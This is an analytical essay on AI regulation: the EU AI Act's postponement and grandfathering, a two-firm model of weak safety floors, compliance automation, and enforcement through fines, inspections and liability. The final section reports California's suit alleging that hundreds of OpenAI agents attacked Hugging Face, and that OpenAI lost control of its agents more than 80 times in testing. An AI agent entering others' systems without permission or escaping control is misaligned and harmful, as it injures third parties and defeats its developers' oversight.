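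0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

The calculation appears to count every company that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. But the true figure could be much lower, because companies that want a delay have a reason to predict high costs.

More importantly, the estimates count what businesses save but not the harm that the postponed duties might have prevented, such as unfair rejections by hiring software. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the whole package of digital reforms "overly simplistic and one-sided". If the postponed duties would have prevented more than a few hundred million euros' worth of harm a year, the delay costs Europeans more than it saves, but nobody has good enough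 data to say whether they would have.

### Cosmetic relief or weaker protection

Some critics think the delay did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk duties excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels mostly gained time for itself. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law firm White & Case similarly advises clients that they have longer to prepare but not materially less to do. The amendment did make some lasting cuts by narrowing the definition of a safety component, moving machinery out of the Act's main regime, and simplifying documents for smaller companies. It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

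Pingen reports that Europe's data protection authorities warned that postponement could weaken fundamental rights while AI is changing quickly, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Legislators kept most of the transparency duties on schedule. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) found the same split over the EU's wider effort to simplify its laws, with companies calling the effort too slow and digital-rights groups saying it goes too far.

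In the Commission's consultation, consumer groups had argued that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that spent €17,500 to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a rival that did nothing. Both now have a reason to wait and see whether the next deadline moves again.

Even so, some delay was hard to avoid by July 2026. If the duties had started on time, conscientious companies would have spent money guessing what the law required, while there would have been few inspectors to check careless ones. The stronger criticism is that the EU twice set a start date before it knew whether the standards would exist.

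### Old power plants and new ones

A legislature that doesn't want to delay a rule for everyone can exempt existing products. This is often fair, since the owners built or bought them under the old rules. But the exemption also makes existing products more valuable compared with new ones.

Another of Sunstein's paradoxes is that strict regulation of new risks can increase total risk, and American power plants are the usual example. Under the Clean Air Act and its 1977 amendments, new coal plants had to meet strict limits, which in practice required expensive equipment to remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Existing plants were mostly exempt unless their owners modified them substantially. Congress expected the old plants to close within a few decades, but many owners kept them running, partly because a replacement would have to meet the new limits.

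Suppose, for illustration, that an old plant emits 100 units of pollution a year. Under a moderate limit, its owner would replace it at once with a plant that emits 20. Under a strict limit, a new plant would emit only 5 but cost more, so the owner keeps the old one for ten more years. Over 20 years the emissions are

moderate limit: 20 × 20 = 400

strict limit: (10 × 100) + (10 × 5) = 1,050

The strict limit more than doubles the pollution. But if it delayed the replacement by only two years, the total would be 290, and the strict limit would be better. The break-even delay in this example is a little over three years, so the argument depends on how long owners wait.

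The evidence is mixed on whether exempting old power plants increased pollution. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found that generating units from 1978 or earlier supplied 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but emitted 75% of the sulphur dioxide. These figures do not show how much of that pollution the exemption caused. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied electric utilities from 1969 to 1983 and found that stricter treatment of new plants had kept older ones in service longer, but they could not show that this had significantly raised emissions. In 1990, Congress reduced the problem by placing a national cap on sulphur dioxide that covered both old and new plants.

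### AI systems sold before the deadline

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. The 2026 amendment clarifies that a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the duties. Delaying the deadline therefore also enlarged the exemption. As Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted of the original proposal, the cut-off moved with the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, so another 16 months of new products can qualify.

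In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, gave the example of hiring software. If a company markets such a system before December 2, 2027, the system could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned in the same article that companies had an incentive to rush out their riskiest systems first, because those carry the most obligations.

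The strength of that incentive depends on the cost of complying. If the Commission is right that a company pays at most about €17,500, few would rearrange a product launch to avoid it. But if the duties are as heavy as some businesses say, the exemption is worth a lot of money and companies will work hard to qualify for it.

AI systems also become outdated much faster than power plants. A coal plant can run for 50 years with little change, while a company that froze its hiring software in 2027 would probably lose customers to better products within a few years. But the exemption could discourage improvements to software that customers rarely replace. A provider that discovers a bias might choose a small patch over a redesign, because a redesign could bring the whole system under the Act. Laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply to the old system, as would the Act's outright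 bans.

Elsewhere in the Act, legislators gave existing products a deadline instead of an open-ended exemption.

| Already on the market | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk system for private users | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose model sold before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video, sold before August 2026 | December 2, 2026, for the duty to mark its output as artificial |

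A final compliance date for private high-risk systems would remove most of the incentive to rush a product to market or freeze its design, while still giving companies time to adapt.

### Letting AI do the compliance work

Much of the case for delays and exemptions would weaken if compliance became cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will make it cheap. They expect AI systems to run required tests, report the results, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The compliance costs they cite suggest that the potential savings are large. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one study found that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

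Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger". A legislature would pass an AI rule now, but the rule would take effect only when AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and the trigger addresses a concern on each side. People who fear premature rules would know that the cost will be low, while those who fear late rules would not have to win another vote. The trigger would also help start-ups, which are less able than large companies to bear compliance costs.

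Because the trigger depends on the cost of compliance, the danger may arrive before the rule takes effect. For example, a model might be able to help with a cyberattack before any tool can cheaply document its safeguards. Someone would also have to decide when the trigger had been met. AI developers would know most about what the tools can do, and a developer that wanted to postpone the rule would have a reason to understate it. The trigger therefore suits rules that address moderate harms and require a lot of paperwork better than rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

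Automation also leaves some compliance costs in place. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as writing a report, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. They expect more of the costs to remain than does the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who has argued that AI will bring compliance costs close to zero. An AI system can write up a test in minutes, but if the model fails, the developer still has to fix it or give up the sale.

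A regulator may also learn less from documents that are cheap to produce. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it costs less for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. Suppose approval is worth $100,000 to a developer. A careful developer can write a convincing safety case for $20,000 because it already has the evidence, while a careless one would have to spend $150,000 to fabricate it. Only the careful developer applies, so the regulator can infer from an application that the developer is careful. If AI cuts the costs to $1,000 and $2,000, both apply, and a regulator that can't check the contents can't tell which developer is careful.

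That loss matters only where the expense was informative, and often it was not, as with the Nimrod's costly safety case. A high price may mean only that a company can afford lawyers. But people who only approve a machine's draft may miss problems they would have found by writing it themselves.

A regulator could rely less on written arguments and more on results it can check. A careless developer can easily generate a fluent safety case, but would find it harder to fake a test that officials repeat on the same model. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that properly using an approved compliance tool could count as evidence of compliance, and that regulators should also automate their own oversight. This approach would work best if the tool sent its raw results directly to the regulator, so the company could not select or rewrite them first.

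Automation would help Alice if she spent most of her time on forms and correspondence with the agency. In the essay, though, her manager wants her to fix the model's face recognition, and a tool that only writes reports wouldn't do that for her.

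## How a weak rule on one firm can lower the effort of another

A rule can also change the behaviour of a firm that has no duties under it. Many AI products pass through at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular job, such as summarising doctors' notes. If the law makes only the second company responsible for safety, the first may put less work into safety because it knows the second has to make up the difference.

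*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this idea mathematically and finds that a rule of this kind can leave the final product less safe than no rule would. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in July 2026, according to *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). That headline is broader than the result, which applies only to some weak rules.

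### Two firms and one product

The developer of the general-purpose model moves first and brings the product to a safety level b₀. The specialist sees this level and raises it to b₁, or leaves it where it is. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × b₁, and the firms divide it. Their profits are

developer: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

specialist: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here d is the developer's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. Each firm pays only for its own improvement, and because of the squares, each further step costs more than the last. If either firm pulls out, both earn nothing. Before the firms start, a regulator may set a floor, or minimum safety level, for one or both of them.

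If r = 2, d = ½ and c₀ = c₁ = 1, and the firms can't change how they share revenue, the developer earns b₁ − b₀² and the specialist earns b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

We solve for the specialist's choice first because it moves last. If it adds x to the product's safety, it gains x in revenue and pays x², so with no rule its best choice is always x = 0.5. The developer can therefore count on a final level of b₀ + 0.5. The developer's profit is b₀ + 0.5 − b₀², which is highest at b₀ = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

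Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.8, which is below the 1.0 the product already reaches. The rule lowers final safety to 0.8 because the developer stops investing. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must raise safety from 0 to 0.8 alone, and it will, because a profit of 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16 is better than none. The developer then has no costs and earns 0.80, more than the 0.75 it earned before. Investing a little would gain it nothing, because any investment up to 0.3 leaves the final level at 0.8.

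An inspector who looked only at the specialist would think the rule was working, because the specialist now adds 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the product passes.

### Which floors backfire

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | b₀ | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
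| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A developer that invests nothing earns an amount equal to the specialist's floor, so it gains from free-riding only when the floor is above the 0.75 it usually earns. Once the floor reaches 1.0, the product is at least as safe as it was without a rule. With these numbers, a floor on the specialist alone makes the product less safe if it is between 0.75 and 1.0, and has no effect if it is lower.

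A strict floor on the specialist alone does raise safety. With a floor of 1.2, the specialist would lose money if it did all the work, so the developer contributes about 0.10, just enough to keep the specialist from leaving. But the specialist then makes no profit and would quit at the first unexpected cost. Laufer and colleagues note that rules on specialists alone often benefit the developer, which can use the rules to reduce the specialist's profits.

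With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, both firms earn more than they would with no rule. The developer invests exactly 0.6, because a little more would not change the final level, and the specialist adds the other 0.6. Each earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. With no rule, both invest too little even for their own good, because each pays the full cost of its improvements but receives only half of the revenue they bring in.

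The two firms could not get the same result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had invested 0.6, the specialist would earn 0.85 by stopping at 1.1, which is more than it would earn at 1.2. The developer would then earn 0.74, less than if it had never agreed, so it would not invest the extra 0.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain by cooperating but at least one does better by breaking the deal. The two floors work as a commitment device because the law requires each firm to do its part.

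Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The explanation does not fit OpenAI's August 2026 request to California very well, because the duties OpenAI proposed would bind rival developers and not the firms that build on its models.

If the law held the developer to the 0.5 it already invests, no floor on the specialist could backfire. But a lower floor on the developer may not be enough. With floors of 0.2 for the developer and 0.8 for the specialist, the developer earns 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76 by doing the minimum, which is more than the 0.75 it earns by investing 0.5, and final safety still falls to 0.8.

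### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some floor on the specialist alone that backfires when costs rise with the square of the improvement, as in this example, and both firms receive some of the revenue, whatever the split. A floor on the specialist backfires when it is below the safety level the firms would reach without a rule and the developer earns more by leaving the specialist to do the bare minimum. The researchers expect the result to hold for steeper cost curves too. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

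The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer with 20% of revenue would free-ride only on floors between 0.9 and 1.0, while one with 80% would free-ride on floors starting at about 0.61.

The firms might respond to a new rule by renegotiating the split. Suppose they choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. Under a floor of 0.8, they would cut the developer's share to 40%. The developer would then earn 0.64 whether or not it invested, so it would have no reason to stop investing, and final safety would stay at 1.0. Under a floor of 0.98, preventing free-riding this way would require cutting the developer's share to about 4%, which would leave it little reason to invest. The firms would instead give it about 88%. Each firm would then invest 0.49, and safety would fall slightly, to 0.98.

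Bargaining therefore narrows the harmful range in this example to between roughly 0.88 and 1.0, but doesn't remove it. The 88% deal leaves the specialist with no profit, so it would probably want a separate payment before agreeing. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games under three bargaining rules, including one that maximises the profit of whichever firm earns less. They found floors that backfired under all three.

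Their fuller version of the model adds performance as a second quality that customers pay for. Work on safety may make performance cheaper to improve, as when better training data helps both, or more expensive, as when a filter slows the product down. Let c_sp measure this interaction, with a positive value meaning that work on one makes the other more expensive. Some floor on the specialist backfires if, for both firms,

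c_sp < the smallest of √(c_s × c_p), c_p × r_s / r_p and c_s × r_p / r_s

where c_s and c_p are the costs of safety and performance, and r_s and r_p are what customers pay for each. If all four equal 1, the limit is 1. The formula describes the cases in which firms would invest in both qualities without a rule. If they would invest only in performance, there is no voluntary safety work to lose, and a floor can't backfire.

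Laufer and colleagues prove that raising the floors on both firms slightly increases both firms' profits under a similar condition, except that c_sp must also not be too far below zero. When safety and performance strongly support each other, the market may already reward firms enough for working on both. A rule could still make the product safer, but the firms might not gain from it.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

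The free-riding depends on customers paying for safety, because without a rule the firms have no other reason to invest in it. Carmakers once doubted that customers would pay. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". Robert McNamara was the executive behind the campaign.

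A hospital would probably pay more for software that doesn't invent a patient's allergies, but it has much less reason to pay for an AI system that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid. *Radical Optionality*, a discussion of AI policy, accepts that developers want to avoid catastrophes that would ruin their reputations, but argues that markets handle such risks poorly because much of the harm falls on outsiders. The economic model therefore fits product quality better than catastrophic risk. A developer that guards against catastrophe out of conviction, or because it fears a lawsuit, might continue to do so even when a specialist comes under regulation.

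The model also treats safety as a single number that the regulator can observe, with either firm's work counting equally towards it. Laufer's example of medical software, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, shows why this is too simple. The developer of the underlying AI model can't anticipate every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses inherited from that model.

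If the specialist cannot repair a bad model, the developer can free-ride less, because a specialist that can't meet the floor will leave and the developer will lose the revenue. But this protection may fail if the regulator tests only what the specialist can fix, such as errors in the summaries, because the product could then pass while the developer neglects defences against hackers.

Specialists can also make a model less safe, because retraining it for a new job can weaken its safeguards, even by accident. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it for later work. They assume that a specialist can only add to safety, which is why, in their model, a floor on the developer alone always helps or does nothing. Without that assumption, a specialist could undo the safety work of a developer that had met a strict floor.

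Most of the results assume one developer and one specialist, but a large developer sells the same model for thousands of uses. Suppose a developer has ten equally profitable uses and ten times the costs, so that it would still invest 0.5 without a rule. If the regulator sets a floor for only one use, the harmful range shrinks to between 0.975 and 1.0, and the developer cuts its investment only from 0.50 to 0.45. A city's rule on one kind of software is therefore unlikely to change a large developer's behaviour much. But when the developer does cut back, the other nine products also become less safe, even though no rule applies to them.

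Competition might also help. In the main example, free-riding cuts the specialist's profit from 0.75 to 0.16, so it would have good reason to switch to a developer with a safer model. The specialist could also write safety requirements into its contract, whereas the firms in the example can only agree on how to share revenue. Laufer and colleagues leave both possibilities open. But a small software company may have little bargaining power if only two or three developers have a suitable model.

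Finally, every firm in the model obeys the rule. If a specialist could ignore its floor without penalty, it would add only its usual 0.5, and a developer that had invested nothing would then earn 0.5. Weak enforcement therefore makes free-riding less attractive to the developer.

### Which firms the laws cover

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to identify the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. Laufer objects to asking which single actor is best placed, because a duty on one firm changes what the others do. A law could reconcile the two views by putting the main duty on the software company that knows how doctors will use a product, while still stopping the developer from doing less than it does now. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) also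 favours regulating particular uses along with the whole chain of risk.

Existing rules divide the duties in different ways.

| Rule | Duties on the general-purpose developer | Duties on firms that adapt or use the model |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | Employers publish a bias audit and notify applicants |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents | None |
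| EU AI Act | Documentation and copyright duties, plus risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk | From December 2027, safety and documentation duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |

New York's law sets no limit on bias, so a developer has no minimum standard to exploit. The law otherwise looks most like the rule that backfires, because it places no duties on the software's makers.

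SB 53 puts its duties on the developer. People often call such laws weak, and in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) asks whether such light-touch rules reduce the risk of human extinction. One of his concerns is whether they lead to stronger laws or replace them. Laufer and colleagues use "weak" more narrowly, to mean a floor no higher than the safety level firms would reach anyway. Their result gives no reason to expect SB 53 to backfire.

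The EU regulates both developers and specialists, as Fast Company Middle East notes, but their duties start on different dates. Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, while most of those for high-risk systems have yet to start. The EU is therefore regulating developers before specialists, which is the safer order in the model. But the developers' duties may be less demanding than they look. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the reporting duty has gaps that could leave incidents like the attack on Hugging Face unreported, unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

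The theoretical model's prediction may apply most closely after December 2027, when a company builds hiring software on a general-purpose AI model without systemic risk. The company will have to meet accuracy and security requirements, but the AI model's developer will mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright. Whether the company's requirements are weak will depend largely on technical standards that are still unfinished.

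Laufer and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, not observations of real companies. Laufer describes the model as "not a measure of any existing law". Researchers could use the EU's rules to test the argument by comparing AI models just above and just below the systemic-risk threshold, before and after the duties for high-risk systems begin, to see whether developers with lighter duties cut back more on safety. Developers would need to disclose how much safety work they do on each model, or let outsiders test the models before specialists adapt them.

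## Fines, inspections and liability: making compliance worth a firm's while

The two-firm model assumes that every firm obeys the rules that apply to it, but a real firm may find it cheaper to disobey. The economist Gary Becker set out the comparison in 1968, in a paper on crime. A firm that weighs only money complies when

k < p × (F + L)

where k is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone catches and punishes a violation, F is the fine, and L is whatever else the firm would then lose, such as customers or a lawsuit. A legislature can raise F by changing one number in a statute. Raising p takes inspectors, who need some way of seeing what the firm does.

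### How large the fines are

New York's hiring law sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a whole year would owe at most 365 × $1,500 = $547,500. Suppose that an audit, notices and legal advice cost $50,000 a year, and leave L aside. The employer complies if

p > 50,000 / 547,500, or about 9%

At the lowest fine, the yearly total is $182,500 and p has to be above 27%. *Null Compliance* points out that the law does not specify whether a violation is one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, the fines could be far larger.

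In two years, the city checked the audits of only 32 companies, all of which had published one. For an employer that published nothing, the chance of punishment was probably close to zero, well below 9%.

Publishing an audit also costs more than the auditor's bill, because a rejected applicant can use a bad result in court. If publication adds a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs $2 million, k rises by $100,000 and the employer complies only if p is above 27%, even at the highest fine. The extra cost falls mainly on employers with the most biased tools, so the fine is least effective against the firms the law most needs to reach. Legislators could bring k back to $50,000 by barring published audits as evidence, but victims of discrimination would then lose some of their best evidence.

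AI laws with similar aims set very different fines for developers. The table shows the most expensive duty that each fine alone could make a developer carry out, if the developer had worldwide revenue of 20 billion dollars or euros and p were 10%.

| Law | Highest fine | For this developer | Cost the fine can justify at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
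| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million | €60 million |

The developer in the earlier example would lose $20 million by waiting four weeks for outside tests. A single SB 53 fine would not make it wait, even if the developer were certain to pay the fine. The European fine would be enough if p, the probability of paying it, were above roughly 3%. Both comparisons use the maximum fine, though, and a first violation may cost a developer much less.

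The chance of punishment under SB 53 is also uncertain, because no official routinely checks whether developers follow their plans. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could raise that chance if they can see more than the documents developers publish.

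For some companies, L matters more than the fine. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations, and Waymo then took them off highways in its other markets too. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a transport journalist who thinks the company feared that losing its reputation for safety would threaten its expansion. But the public could see what Waymo's cars were doing, and a video of one trying to get around highway patrol vehicles had drawn nearly 1.8 million views. If a developer skips an internal test, its customers may never hear about it, and then its reputation won't suffer.

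Firms also comply more often than the formula predicts. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington noted that American factories seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were rare and fines small. He showed that a regulator with few inspectors can get this result by concentrating on past offenders. A first fine is then a smaller punishment than the years of closer scrutiny that follow it. Some managers also obey the law because it is the law, which the formula doesn't account for.

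### Lower fines for firms that report themselves

A regulator can learn of violations without finding them if firms have a reason to report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 how large the incentive should be. Suppose the fine for a violation is $10 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, so a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay $1 million. If the regulator charges slightly less than $1 million for a self-reported violation, a firm that has broken the rule will prefer to report it. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and can send its inspectors elsewhere. The firm still expects a violation to cost about $1 million, so it has almost as much reason as before to avoid one.

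The fine for a firm that reports its own violation has to be less than the full $10 million, or nobody would report, but it can't be zero, or a firm could break the rule for free by confessing. How large it can be depends on p, the chance that inspectors would catch the firm anyway. If they would catch only 1% of violators, the regulator could charge a self-reporting firm no more than $100,000. A regulator that never finds violations on its own therefore can't charge much for confessed ones.

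Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy in place since 1995, a firm that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still collect whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule, which removes the profit from breaking it first and reporting it later.

With AI, early self-reporting may also let other people limit the damage. A company that hears within an hour that an escaped model has stolen its passwords can change them.

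Kaplow and Shavell's argument works when the firm knows that it has broken the rule. An AI developer may have to run expensive tests to find out, and if the answer creates a duty to pay, it may prefer not to ask. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that violates a rule. Testing for the flaw costs $100,000, a reported flaw costs $1 million, and an unreported one still carries a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. The developer's expected costs are

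if it tests: $0.1m + 0.2 × $1m = $0.3m

if it does not test: 0.2 × 0.1 × $10m = $0.2m

The developer saves $100,000 by staying ignorant. Cutting the charge for a reported flaw to $400,000 would reduce the cost of testing to $180,000, and the developer would then test. But the lower charge would also apply to developers that knew about a flaw all along, and they would have less reason to prevent it.

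*Null Compliance* calls this behaviour deliberate ignorance and predicts it among New York's employers. A legislature can respond by requiring the test itself and fining firms that skip it. For an inspector, proving that a developer ran no test is much easier than proving that its managers suspected a flaw. But a required test covers only the flaws that the rule's writers thought of.

### Random inspections

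Good evidence that inspections reduce harm comes from Californian workplaces. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the workplaces selected with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of the claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival. The study could have missed a small loss of jobs, but would probably have detected a large one. The researchers estimated that each inspection was worth roughly $355,000 to workers and employers, assuming the effect lasted about five years.

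These results are persuasive because the inspected workplaces were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others to begin with. Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, and such places tend to improve anyway, because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another.

Random inspections would also address the gap in New York's enforcement, because an employer could no longer reduce its risk by publishing nothing. If 5,000 employers there used covered tools, the city would have to inspect about 460 a year to bring p to 9%, and more if inspectors missed some violations. Even a small random sample would let the city estimate how many covered employers break the law, which it cannot do from complaints. If inspectors found violations at 30 of 100 randomly chosen covered employers, the estimated citywide rate would be 30%, give or take nine percentage points.

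Advanced AI companies are harder to inspect than factories. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, but an AI company's fault may be in the settings of a monitoring program. There are also too few leading developers for it to make much sense to choose at random which ones to inspect. A regulator could instead inspect all of them and choose at random what to examine, such as one training run out of 50 or a week of monitoring logs. Developers would then have to keep all their runs and logs in order, since they could not predict which ones the inspector would pick.

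### Paying for the harm

Fines and inspections both enforce a requirement, so they improve safety only if meeting the requirement does. Liability makes a firm pay for the injuries its product causes, so the government does not have to say in advance what the firm should test. Under strict liability the firm pays even if it took reasonable care, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it did not.

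Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance a year of an accident that does $500 million of harm, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4%. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the developer's expected damages by 0.006 × $500 million = $3 million a year, so the developer pays for it. The developer can't gain by gaming a proxy for safety, because it can lower its damages only by preventing harm or by hiding that it was responsible.

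It can be easy for a firm to escape liability for harm its AI model helped cause. Someone who loses money to a hacker may never learn which model the hacker used, and a court may not accept that the model made any difference. Lawsuits also take years, and the managers who saved money on safety may have left by the time the firm pays.

A catastrophe raises a different problem, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million a year would again lower the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.4%.

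value to everyone: 0.006 × $100bn = $600m

value to the developer: 0.006 × $10bn = $60m

The precaution is worth six times its price, but the developer is better off not taking it. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Larger fines do not help, because the developer cannot pay those either.

Compulsory insurance can extend what liability covers. If the law required the same developer to carry $30 billion of insurance, and the insurer set premiums to match the risk, the precaution would save $180 million a year in premiums, so the developer would buy it. The developer would also pay for its risk every year, not only after a disaster.

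American employers have long had to insure against injuries to their workers, and among larger employers, those with more claims pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would have been at least a fifth higher without this system. But injuries at work are common, so an insurer can tell a careful employer from a careless one by its claims record, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers would have to base premiums on test scores and safety plans, the proxies that liability was supposed to avoid. If premiums don't depend on a developer's conduct, insurance may make the developer less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents.

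Insurers also have limited money. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, operators of American nuclear plants must buy the private insurance available, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared industry fund after a serious accident. Together these cover about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. An AI catastrophe on the scale in the example would cost several times as much.

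In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, by adding damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If one attack in 1,000 of a certain kind would cause $100 billion of harm, the court would add $100 million in damages for each attack that did not. A developer could usually afford that, and would have a reason to prevent near misses. But nobody knows how to estimate odds like the one in 1,000 used here. The extra damages would also make it expensive for developers to admit near misses.

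Liability is politically difficult too. The vetoed SB 1047 would have held developers liable for catastrophic harm, but SB 53 does not. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* suggested that the law could still strengthen lawsuits indirectly, because published safety policies help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also use general law against an AI developer after an incident, without an AI-specific rule. California did so on November 16, 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in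 a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California makes two claims against OpenAI. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, it alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

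The front page of the complaint cites the statutes behind these two claims but not SB 53, and press accounts describe no separate claim under it. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. The general laws are attractive to a prosecutor because the state can win on public nuisance without showing that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, whose meaning OpenAI disputes, or that the attack met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI also could not have avoided the nuisance claim by promising less, whereas a company that had said little about its safeguards would have been harder to accuse of making misleading statements. MLex reported that the Attorney General's office had said earlier that it would apply decades-old laws to AI, including the Unfair Competition Law.

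The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money people lost through unfair practices, and give up any profits from those practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, would owe $400,000 between them. If each misleading message to a customer counted, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The old law may therefore carry larger fines than the one California wrote for frontier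 AI.

A court order could matter more than the money, because it could require particular safeguards during testing and a judge could punish OpenAI for ignoring them. Taking away profits is less promising because the agents were running on experimental models, so it would be hard to say how much OpenAI earned by testing them carelessly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed steps the company had taken since July, including stronger safeguards and the publication of technical and independent reports. If other developers have had similar incidents, his complaint has some merit, though similar conduct by others does not usually excuse a violation. The suit's deterrent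 effect depends on whether other developers now expect to be sued after an incident of their own.

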